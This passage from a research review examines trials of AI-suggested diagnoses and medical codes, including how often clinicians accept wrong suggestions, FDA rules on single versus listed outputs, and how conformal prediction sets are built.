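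The gain in correct entries was therefore large. Clinicians added 6,277 more entries in areas with prompts than in areas without them. If all the unsupported entries were wrong, clinicians accepted about 700 wrong prompts, which would leave about 5,600 extra correct entries. This estimate assumes that clinicians were equally accurate when they added problems unaided, but the researchers did not audit those entries.

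The audit is less reassuring about how carefully clinicians checked the prompts. In earlier tests, the rules behind the prompts were right for 91.7% of the patients they identified. The prompts that clinicians accepted were slightly less accurate than that, when they should have been more accurate if clinicians had rejected many of the wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the prompts appeared only when a condition was missing from the list, and the rules may be wrong more often for such patients. Still, the accepted prompts may have been accurate more because the rules were good than because clinicians checked them carefully.

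Most of the prompts that clinicians did not accept were probably also correct. If 90% of the 17,043 prompts were correct, more than half of the total were correct but not accepted. Clinicians explicitly dismissed only about a fifth of the prompts and did not respond to more than a third.

Greenbaum and colleagues had reviewers rate presenting problems recorded in the emergency department on a four-point scale. After suggestions were added, average completeness rose from 3.35 to 3.66 and overall quality from 3.38 to 3.72. Precision also rose slightly, though possibly by chance. The entries therefore seem to have become more complete without becoming less exact. But average ratings don't measure how often nurses chose a wrong problem because the right one was not among the five suggestions.

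Asensio Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully verify whether the concept a clinician picked matched what the clinician meant. The typed text was often very short, such as "Diab mel 2" for type 2 diabetes. But specialists could have coded a sample of the entries without seeing the clinicians' choices, which would have given some idea of how often clinicians picked a concept that was close to what they meant but not the same.

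Jiang-Kells and colleagues argue that wrong suggestions from MiADE are unlikely to cause safety problems because a clinician has to review them first. However, their safety workshops identified failure to vet suggestions properly as a risk. McErlean and colleagues received no reports of safety incidents, but clinicians accepted only about 500 suggestions during the study.

Wright and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the entries in the four-system trial, but they did look for effects on care at one site. They compared the groups on 17 combinations of condition and quality measure, such as whether patients with heart disease had a cholesterol test, and found no reliable difference on any of them.

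For some conditions, the trial was too small to detect a realistic effect. Prompts raised the recording of heart attacks by only 9 percentage points. If recording a diagnosis made a cholesterol test 5 points more likely, testing would differ between the groups by less than half a point, far too little to detect with fewer than 900 patients in each. For hyperlipidaemia, the same assumption gives a difference of about 1.5 points, which should have been detectable in a comparison of almost 60,000 patients.

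A likelier explanation for hyperlipidaemia is that doctors already knew about it. In both groups, about 84% of these patients were taking medication for it, and the software used medications as one of its clues. A rule that infers a disease from its treatment will often find patients whose doctors are already treating them. Adding the code then helps a researcher or a new doctor find the diagnosis, but gives the treating doctor little reason to do anything differently.

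## Randomised experiments with lists of diagnoses

Physicians in experiments with lists of diagnoses do not yet know what is wrong with the patient, unlike the doctors who saw prompts for hyperlipidaemia. They have to work out the diagnosis, and they often cannot check a suggestion until test results arrive.

These experiments can still inform the use of code lists. The researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can compare people with and without a list, both when the list is right and when it is wrong. Few coding studies have done this. The results probably apply more to coding conditions the clinician has not fully worked out than to coding a diagnosis already made.

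The scoring also differs. Most of these experiments let participants write down three or more possible diagnoses and count the case as correct if any of them is right, so an extra wrong diagnosis doesn't lower the score. In a clinic, an extra wrong diagnosis might only lead to another test, whereas an extra wrong code puts a false statement in the patient's record.

### A list that was right half the time

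Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, asked 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to diagnose 16 real patients from written histories and vital signs. Another hospital had admitted the patients within a day of an outpatient visit, and software had questioned them and written up their histories. Eleven of the physicians also saw the software's ten most likely diagnoses for each patient. Each physician had two minutes per case to list up to three diagnoses.

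The researchers picked the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in exactly eight of the 16, which set coverage at 50%.

| Cases | With list | Without list | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11.4 points |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% | −8.0 points |
| All 16 cases | 57.4% | 56.3% | +1.1 points |

From these figures, break-even coverage is 8.0 ÷ (11.4 + 8.0), or about 41%. The list made almost no difference overall because the researchers set its coverage only slightly above that point. At 80% coverage, the same gain and loss would raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, if physicians checked the list as carefully as they did here.

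The break-even coverage of 41% is very uncertain, because neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the list's effect could range from zero to a gain of 23 points on listed cases, and from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 6 on unlisted cases. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat each physician's 16 answers as independent. The paper's totals also imply that physicians without the list gave one more correct answer on listed cases than its breakdown shows, which would put break-even coverage at 44%.

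Physicians without the list also did much worse on the cases that the software missed, which limited the harm the list could do. But some of the illnesses the software missed were common. Its ten suggestions for a 73-year-old woman with fever and a cough did not include pneumonia.

When the right diagnosis was on the list, physicians left it out of their answers 15.9% of the time. Harada and colleagues call these omission errors, and this report calls them rejected correct suggestions. In 14.8% of all answers, every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong suggestion from the list. They count these as commission errors, although physicians without the list may have thought of some of the same wrong diagnoses.

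Interns made this kind of error in 25% of their answers, compared with 9.4% for fully trained physicians. Interns with the list were still more accurate than interns without it (47.9% against 37.5%). The trial included only five interns, but the pattern resembles the one among interns in Gao's coding study.

The list did not save time. Physicians who had it took a median of 103 seconds per case and those who didn't took 90, a difference that could be due to chance.

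### Suggestions that replaced physicians' own ideas

The list changed what physicians wrote much more than it changed their scores. In a second paper, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), the same researchers found that 70.2% of the diagnoses physicians wrote with the list matched one of the software's ten. Even without the list, 55.1% matched, because physicians often thought of the same possibilities unaided.

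The difference was 10 percentage points for the diagnosis that physicians put first, 18 for the second and 19 for the third. Physicians therefore relied on the list most for their less likely alternatives.

Physicians who saw the list and those who did not both averaged about 2.8 diagnoses per case, so the suggestions replaced other ideas. In the eight cases where the list lacked the answer, physicians who saw it wrote an average of 1.2 diagnoses that were not on it, compared with 1.7 for physicians who did not see it. Only diagnoses missing from the list could have been right in these cases, so physicians who saw it had fewer chances of finding the answer.

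Harada and colleagues think physicians could partly tell when the list was wrong, but their results show no sign that physicians relied on it less in those cases. Physicians who saw the list chose a diagnosis from it 84% of the time when it contained the correct one and 56% of the time when it did not. The gap was about the same among physicians who never saw the list, whose diagnoses matched it 71% and 40% of the time. Seeing the list therefore raised the match by 13 points when it contained the correct diagnosis and by 16 points when it did not.

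The list raised the match by 27 points among interns but by only 7 among fully trained physicians, and the 7-point rise could be due to chance. Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the others said they came up with their own diagnoses first. Physicians might rely on a list less if the software asked them to judge the list before using it.

### Better lists but similar first choices

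A list of suggested diagnoses is useful only if it helps physicians who are stuck more than searching the internet or a medical reference, which they can already do. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using lists from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. AMIE is old by current standards because it builds on PaLM 2, a model from 2023.

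Twenty American specialists in internal medicine worked on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints them as diagnostic puzzles. Two physicians read each case, and each wrote three to ten possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other could also use AMIE. The suggested first question was a request for AMIE's ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them, and physicians could then ask their own questions.

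| | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list | Right diagnosis first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped physicians name more of the right possibilities, but they ranked the right one first about as often with search alone. Part of the improvement may come from listing more diagnoses, since physicians listed an average of 6.4 unaided, 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE.

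The 7-point advantage over search may still be too low, because the AMIE group started with lower accuracy. Physicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11 with AMIE, compared with 37 and 12 with search. These counts imply that accuracy rose by about 21 points from 31% with AMIE, and by about 8 points from 36% with search.

Physicians using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, even though they could see scans and tables of test results that the model could not. They must have passed over some of its correct suggestions. McDuff and colleagues report from interviews that physicians tended to anchor on their first list. Having to write that list before seeing any suggestions may have strengthened this tendency.

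Revising the list took an average of 7.29 minutes with AMIE and 7.19 with search. The researchers had already loaded the text of each case into AMIE. In a clinic, someone would have to write that text first, unless the software could read it from the record.

### Suggestions during a simulated consultation

Physicians reading a written case get all the relevant facts at once, but in a consultation they have to decide what to ask, so an early suggestion could affect their questions as well as their diagnosis. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this with 13 family physicians in Madrid, who held 260 spoken consultations on difficult cases simulated by a language model.

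In 140 of the consultations, an assistant made by Medsys AI listened in and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. Physicians then gave up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, at least one diagnosis was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

The first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a gain of 9.2 points, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant.

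The assistant also generated suggestions during the other 120 consultations but did not display them. Like the hidden prompts in Wright's larger trial, these gave Cusacovich and colleagues a comparison that Harada's count of commission errors lacked. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in their first diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time even if they could not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and showing the suggestion could plausibly have changed the rate by anything from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise.

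The published counts suggest that right and wrong suggestions influenced physicians about equally, as they did in Japan. When the main suggestion was right, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 82% of consultations where they could see it and 64% where they could not.

Break-even coverage can also be estimated for the first diagnosis, assuming that when the suggestion was right, any correct first diagnosis counted as a match. On that assumption, when the suggestion was wrong, physicians got the first diagnosis right in 6 of 51 consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 14 of 47 if they could not. This loss of about 18 points roughly equals the gain from seeing a correct suggestion, so the assistant's main suggestion has to be right about half the time to break even. It was right in 62% of consultations, which leaves a modest margin, but the estimate rests on small numbers.

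The 12.3-point gain would probably be smaller in practice. Physicians in both groups had to work without reference books or the internet, and physicians in McDuff's study improved by about 8 points with search alone. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which provided the assistant. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

The assistant appeared to help most with hard cases. Accuracy was 44 points higher with it in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest. However, the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unaided physicians often got wrong. A case that these physicians missed by chance would therefore count as hard, and the assistant would seem to help with it even if it had no effect.

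### Trials with stronger models

Two other trials from 2026 found large improvements in the first choice of diagnosis. The first was *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave 97 participants, most of them French kidney specialists, a set of complex cases. One group answered unaided. Those in the other group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

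The right diagnosis was among the final three in 57.5% of answers with suggestions and 37.2% of those without. It was listed first in 51.5% and 33.0%, respectively. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1% on the same cases, so physicians again lost part of the benefit by rejecting correct suggestions. Physicians corrected fewer than half of the 178 answers where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

Wrong suggestions seemed to do very little harm, but the sample is too small to show that physicians reliably resist bad advice. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the physician saw a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. If it was right for 77% of them, only about 16 came with a wrong suggestion, which makes the error rate about one in 16.

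An experiment with 46 physicians found much less resistance to wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when a language model gave them wrong advice. They kept it 92% of the time when the advice had no citation, but only 35% of the time when it had a supporting one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment did not test lists, but it supports the concern that showing coders a passage of evidence, as MKE-Coder does, could make them less critical of a wrong code.

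In the second trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 German medical students worked on three cases of rheumatic disease. Half the students, the control group, could use books and websites. The others first did the same and then asked ChatGPT-4o for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. Students with ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group.

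Much of the gain came from a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of students with ChatGPT ranked as their first diagnosis, compared with none in the control group.

In another case, a plausible wrong suggestion led some students away from the correct diagnosis. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group recognised before using the model. ChatGPT's first suggestion was usually juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a related disease that begins in childhood. Only one student had chosen this before seeing the suggestions, but 13 did afterwards, and the share who were right fell to 52.9%. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

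Roemer and colleagues found that before students used ChatGPT, the more confident ones were right more often. Using it made the students more confident, but their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

### First choices and time

The results for the first choice vary much more than the results for the whole list.

| Trial | Right diagnosis among those given, without and with help | Right diagnosis first, without and with help | Time per case, without and with help |
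|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 56.3%, 57.4% | Not reported | 90, 103 seconds (median) |
| McDuff and colleagues (search, AMIE) | 44.5%, 51.8% | 24.3%, 25.2% | 7.19, 7.29 minutes |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3%, 74.6% | 47.8%, 57.0% | 329, 364 seconds |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2%, 57.5% | 33.0%, 51.5% | No reliable difference |
| Roemer and colleagues | 47.1%, 91.2% | 32.4%, 77.5% | 287, 505 seconds |

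One likely reason the results differ is that ChatGPT's first choice was right more often than AMIE's. ChatGPT put the right diagnosis first in 72% of the students' cases. AMIE did so in only 29% of its cases, so physicians could not improve much by copying its order. Only some of the comparison groups could search for information, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Roemer's control group could search and still did far worse.

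How much physicians gain also depends on how accurate they already are. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared eye doctors' answers before and after they saw AMIE's. AMIE's first choice was right 83% of the time. Fellows improved from 78% to 86%, while residents, who were already more accurate than AMIE, stayed about the same, at 90% before and 89% after. The study had no separate control group, so some of the fellows' improvement may come from thinking about the case a second time.

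The figures for the first choice are more relevant to coding, because a clinician usually needs one right code for each condition and cannot enter three alternatives. Spitzer's radiology experiment compared a list with a single suggestion, but none of the trials in the table did, so they cannot show whether the extra items made the first choice better or worse.

None of these trials showed a reliable time saving. Roemer's students took 76% longer with ChatGPT, probably in part because they had to answer each case twice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with ordinary resources took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

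A list of diagnoses replaces little searching, unlike a list of codes. The physician still has to read the case, think about it and consider each suggestion. The lack of time savings here is therefore weak evidence against the savings Levy found with codes.

### Trials with real patients

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested a diagnosis list in four Swiss emergency departments. Each department alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a program that suggests diagnoses from the symptoms a doctor types in. The 1,204 patients had complaints with many possible causes, such as abdominal pain or fainting. Nurses urged doctors to use the program right after taking the history and examining the patient.

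The main measure was whether the patient died, needed unplanned care, went unexpectedly to intensive care or received a different diagnosis within about two weeks. One of these happened to 18% of patients in each group. The median time in the department was also similar, at 4.5 hours with the program and 4.7 without it.

The program may still have improved diagnosis slightly. The diagnosis changed after the visit for 7% of patients with the program and 9% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The main measure would not easily detect a small improvement, because unplanned care can have many causes other than a wrong diagnosis.

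Unlike in McDuff's experiment, the doctors' own lists did not become longer. They recorded only one diagnosis for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it. Hautz and colleagues point out that emergency doctors gather information gradually, look after several patients at once and are often interrupted. A senior doctor also discussed every case, and these discussions may have caught some of the mistakes that a list could have prevented.

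An earlier Swiss study had more favourable results but a weaker design. In *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With a Digital Health History Device*, Healey, Schwitzguebel and Spechbach (2025) gave doctors in Geneva a list of diagnoses based on a questionnaire that patients had filled in. The doctors identified an average of 79.3% of the diagnoses that a senior physician considered appropriate, compared with 70.5% without the list. The difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for other factors. The study was also not truly randomised, because doctors worked without the list for the first 51 patients and with it for the next 50.

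Newer models have not yet clearly benefited patients either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of language-model assistance with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistance and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The trial tested general assistance with care, so it provides little evidence about lists of diagnoses.

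The program in the Swiss emergency trial logged everything that doctors entered and every list they received, but Hautz and colleagues did not report how often the lists included the patient's final diagnosis, which they left for a separate report. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the program failed to suggest the right diagnoses or the doctors failed to use them.

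## Experiments that compare a list with a single answer, and short lists with long ones

People often argue that showing clinicians several suggestions keeps them thinking, whereas a single answer is easy to accept quickly. Doctors are similarly taught to write down a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, so that they don't settle on the first one that comes to mind. But reading a list on a screen doesn't require the doctor to think of each condition, as writing one does.

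The argument has also shaped how the United States regulates medical software.

### How American regulators treat lists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support or provide recommendations to a clinician, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for those recommendations.

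The number of suggestions matters for the third criterion. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA accepted a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, ranked or not, as support for a clinician's decision. A single specific diagnosis did not meet the criterion because the agency thought it directed the decision. A risk score for one disease also counted as a single output.

The FDA's reason was automation bias. It argued that someone who sees only one output is more likely to accept it without considering other information. In a webinar the next month, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA staff said cautiously that this "may be more likely" with one output than with a list. The law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that when software finds one outcome by far the most likely, adding unlikely options could do more harm than good.

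The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and re-issued it on 29 January. Lists still meet the third criterion, and single outputs fail it. However, the FDA (2026) no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software with a single output if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Some risk scores now qualify too. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from March, includes a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease.

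The agency also removed its claim about lists and single outputs from the part of the guidance that interprets the criteria. It still warns of automation bias there, but now links it to how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. The guidance gives developers little help in deciding whether a single suggestion is acceptable. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, points out that the agency has not defined how to judge when only one option is clinically appropriate.

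These rules cover advice about diagnosis, prevention and treatment. The Cures Act separately exempts software for the administrative support of a health care facility, so this test may not apply to a tool that only helps staff find billing codes.

### One answer, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested directly whether a list makes doctors more critical. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. All of them reviewed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed a diagnosis for each case in their own words.

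The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses in order of likelihood, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Software that analyses scans is a medical device under the FDA's rules however it presents its results, but the experiment still tests the assumption the agency made in 2022.

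| Advice | Radiologists | How often the model was right | Gain in accuracy over no help (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% (first item) |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

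The ranges in the last column separate cases where the model's explanation was correct from cases where it was not.

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. The list contained the right answer just as often, in 16 of the 20 cases, but it helped radiologists much less. They were also slightly less accurate with the list than with a single unexplained diagnosis, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

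Radiologists given a list adopted a wrong first item more than twice as often as those given a single answer adopted a wrong one. This result is harder to reconcile with the belief that a list keeps doctors thinking. The radiologists with the list were not more willing to follow advice in general, since they followed a right first item in 75 to 88% of assessments, compared with 81 to 90% for a right single answer and 91 to 94% for a right answer with reasoning.

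These rates and the number of cases the model got wrong imply that radiologists with the list gave the model's wrong first diagnosis in roughly a quarter of all their assessments, compared with about 7% with a single answer and 6% with reasoning. Yet accuracy with the list was only 2.5 points lower than with a single answer, so many of the radiologists who rejected a wrong single answer must have given another wrong diagnosis instead.

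This matters less for coding, because a clinician who knows the diagnosis can usually search for the right code after rejecting a wrong one. A format that makes people reject more wrong suggestions could therefore improve accuracy more in coding than it did here.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named diagnoses gave radiologists a false sense that the list was complete, as in the fault-tree experiments. That could explain why someone fails to think of an unlisted diagnosis, but not why they would pick the first item over the other four. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first item, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Trust in the model's ranking may therefore have mattered as much as the list's apparent completeness.

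The lists were also much wordier than a list of codes. They averaged 209 words, or about 40 per diagnosis, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning and 63 for the single answer. A radiologist with 20 cases to finish may have read the first diagnosis and its justification and skimmed the rest. Five codes with short titles are quicker to compare, although the titles contain no evidence for the reader to check.

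### How far the radiology results can be trusted

The rates for wrong suggestions come from very few cases. The model's first or only diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with a single answer and four with reasoning, so one unusually convincing mistake could change a rate a lot.

They were also different cases in each format, because the researchers ran the model separately for each one. If the mistakes in the lists happened to be more plausible, radiologists would have followed them more often in any format. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the model's help, as physicians did in Cusacovich's simulated consultations.

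Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with reasoning as with the list, so the list's weaker first choices don't seem to explain the whole gap. But this adjustment treats all wrong suggestions as equally misleading.

A stricter comparison used only cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with reasoning, 90% with a single answer and 78% without help. They did about as well with the list as with reasoning, which seems to undermine the main result.

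However, these percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and they are so high that the model was probably right in all eight. If it had been wrong in just one, and radiologists had followed its first item at even the lower of the two rates for the list, accuracy with the list could not have exceeded about 92%. The matched cases therefore suggest that a list does no harm when its first item is right, but they provide almost no information about wrong suggestions, where the formats seemed to differ most.

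The list looked worse in another analysis, which adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the advice and the length of their answers. In that analysis, radiologists with the list were 4.8 points less accurate than those without help. This result is hard to interpret because a list differs from a single answer partly in its length.

Single suggestions can mislead experts as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. So although Spitzer's radiologists followed a wrong single answer relatively infrequently, that may not hold for other tasks. Sánchez considers the evidence of such harm too limited to establish how large or lasting it is.

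GPT-4 is also an old model. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit more accurate models better, since radiologists would see a wrong first item less often. But a more accurate model would also make a single answer safer, so higher accuracy alone is no reason to prefer a list.

### How a prediction set is built

The number of suggestions can vary from patient to patient. In a prediction set, it depends on the model's uncertainty. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set the minimum probability an item needs to be shown.

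Suppose a hospital wants its lists to contain the right code for a diagnosis at least 80% of the time. It runs the model on nine past notes whose right codes are known and records the probability the model gave to each right code:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 25%, 10%

Subtracting each probability from 100 gives a score, which is high when the model did badly:

5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 75, 90

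To find the cut-off, the hospital adds one to the number of notes, multiplies by the target and rounds up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 75. For each new note, the system shows every code with a score of 75 or less, which means a probability of at least 25%.

The table applies this rule to two new notes about patients with possible heart failure.

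| Code | Probability, clear note | Probability, vague note |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chronic systolic heart failure | 92% | 28% |
| Heart failure, unspecified | 5% | 40% |
| Breathlessness | 1% | 14% |
| Ankle swelling | 1% | 11% |
| All other codes together | 1% | 7% |

The clear note gets one suggestion and the vague note gets two. If the hospital raises the target to 90%, the calculation becomes 10 × 0.9 = 9. The cut-off is then the ninth-lowest score, 90, so the system shows every code with a probability of at least 10%. The clear note still gets one suggestion, but the vague note now gets four.

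The method works because the new note should resemble the old ones. The score of its right code is therefore equally likely to land in any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores. In eight of those places the score is no higher than the first cut-off, so the system shows the right code at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model needs longer lists to reach the target.

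Real systems use far more than nine cases. The two experiments below used between 1,180 and 25,000 cases. They also used a refined version of the method that discourages very long sets.

The guarantee is an average, so coverage could be 95% for common diagnoses and 40% for a rare one. It also depends on new notes being like the old ones. When the United States adds codes to ICD-10-CM each October, a model that has never seen them cannot suggest them, whatever cut-off the hospital chose. The basic method assumes one right answer, but a note may need several codes, so a separate set for each condition would fit better than one for the whole note.

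### Three suggestions or a varying number

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with fixed lists of three. Each of 450 members of the public did one of three tasks. They identified household objects in pictures shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in an online comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. For each task, 50 people had no suggestions, 50 had the model's three most likely labels, and 50 had a prediction set.

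The researchers set the prediction sets' target coverage to match that of the three-item lists, so that any advantage would not come simply from including the right answer more often. In the test, the prediction sets' coverage was slightly lower.

| Task | Coverage, three suggestions | Coverage, prediction set | Average length of prediction set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects in pictures | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
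| Emotions in comments | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names in sentences | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with the prediction sets than with fixed lists of three suggestions in all three tasks, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. The fixed lists reliably improved accuracy over no help in only two of the tasks.

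In the emotion task, most errors were wrong labels chosen from the prediction set, not the result of missing answers. People chose a label from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so at least 33% of all their answers were such errors. With three suggestions, the share was at least 39%. A shorter list seems to have helped mainly by giving people fewer wrong labels to choose from. In coding, the equivalent would be leaving out similar but wrong codes when the model gives a high probability to the specific code.

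The pattern across examples supports this, since prediction sets helped most when they contained a single label. On the picture task, replacing a weak model with a strong one raised accuracy much more with prediction sets than with fixed lists. The stronger model's sets contained only one label more often, while the fixed lists still had three.

In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets for emotions from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77 while aiming for the same coverage. Accuracy was 56.9%, about two percentage points lower than with the shorter sets. This is consistent with the earlier results, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

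The effect on time was less consistent. People sorting names were faster with prediction sets than with three suggestions or no help. In the other two tasks, neither kind of list made a reliable difference. But all 10 or 20 possible labels were already on the screen, so the suggestions could not save anyone a search. A coder choosing among thousands of codes could save more time.

Unlike most clinicians, the participants could also see on screen how often the suggestions included the right answer, and they were shown the correct answer after each attempt. They could therefore learn when to trust the list, whereas a clinician who picks a vague heart failure code may never find out that it was too vague.

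A prediction set can be either a list or a single answer, because it shows only one item when the model is confident enough. The FDA gives a similar example, a program that shows one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a set built for 90% coverage can leave out alternatives that are only fairly unlikely, and the FDA has not said how improbable an alternative must be to be left out.

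### Long lists and unfamiliar cases

Zhang and colleagues compared four screens in their experiment with distorted pictures, which produced losses like those in Levy's study. A quarter of the participants saw no suggestions, a quarter saw the model's top suggestion, a quarter its top ten, and a quarter a prediction set. Everyone labelled 16 pictures and could search all the categories. Four resembled the model's training pictures, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

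Across the experiment, estimated accuracy was 41% without suggestions, 63% with one, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. The length of the list made little difference on average, but its effect differed greatly between kinds of picture.

The clearest test of length comes from distorted pictures that were still easy for the model. All three kinds of display always included the right label, so they differed mainly in how many wrong labels they added. People were right 89.6% of the time with one suggestion, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with the prediction sets, which averaged 5 labels for half of these pictures and 28 for the other half. Extra options can lower accuracy even when the right one is always there. Length may not be the only reason, because the prediction sets, unlike the other two displays, did not show the model's confidence.

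However, there is no way to be sure in advance that a system's top suggestion is right. On undistorted pictures that were hard for the model, the top suggestion was right less than half the time. For the half of these pictures with shorter sets, which averaged eight labels, people were right 74.2% of the time with the sets, 64.5% with ten suggestions and 55.6% with one. The uncertainty ranges for the sets and the ten suggestions overlap, but a few alternatives seem to have helped on these pictures.

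For the other half, the sets averaged about 52 labels and accuracy with them was 52.8%. Part of that drop is probably due to harder pictures, because the model produces long sets for pictures that are hard for it to classify, and these are often hard for people too.

Distorted pictures that were hard for the model gave the most striking results. The table shows how often people were right, with the coverage of each display in brackets.

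| Hard distorted pictures | No suggestions | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Prediction set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

In the second row, ten suggestions did more harm than one. The list of ten included the right answer twice as often as the single suggestion, yet people who saw the list were about 11 points less accurate. A list that lacked the right answer seems to have held people back more than a single wrong label did, which fits the radiologists' behaviour. Each row covers only ten pictures, though, and the first row shows that ten suggestions can beat one when they contain the right answer much more often.

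Participants' accounts of their strategies are consistent with this. About 60% of those who saw one suggestion said they explored the map of related categories to find a better match, compared with 23% of those who saw ten and 28% of those with prediction sets. People may find it easier to notice that one label is wrong than to reject ten, particularly if some of the ten are close to correct.

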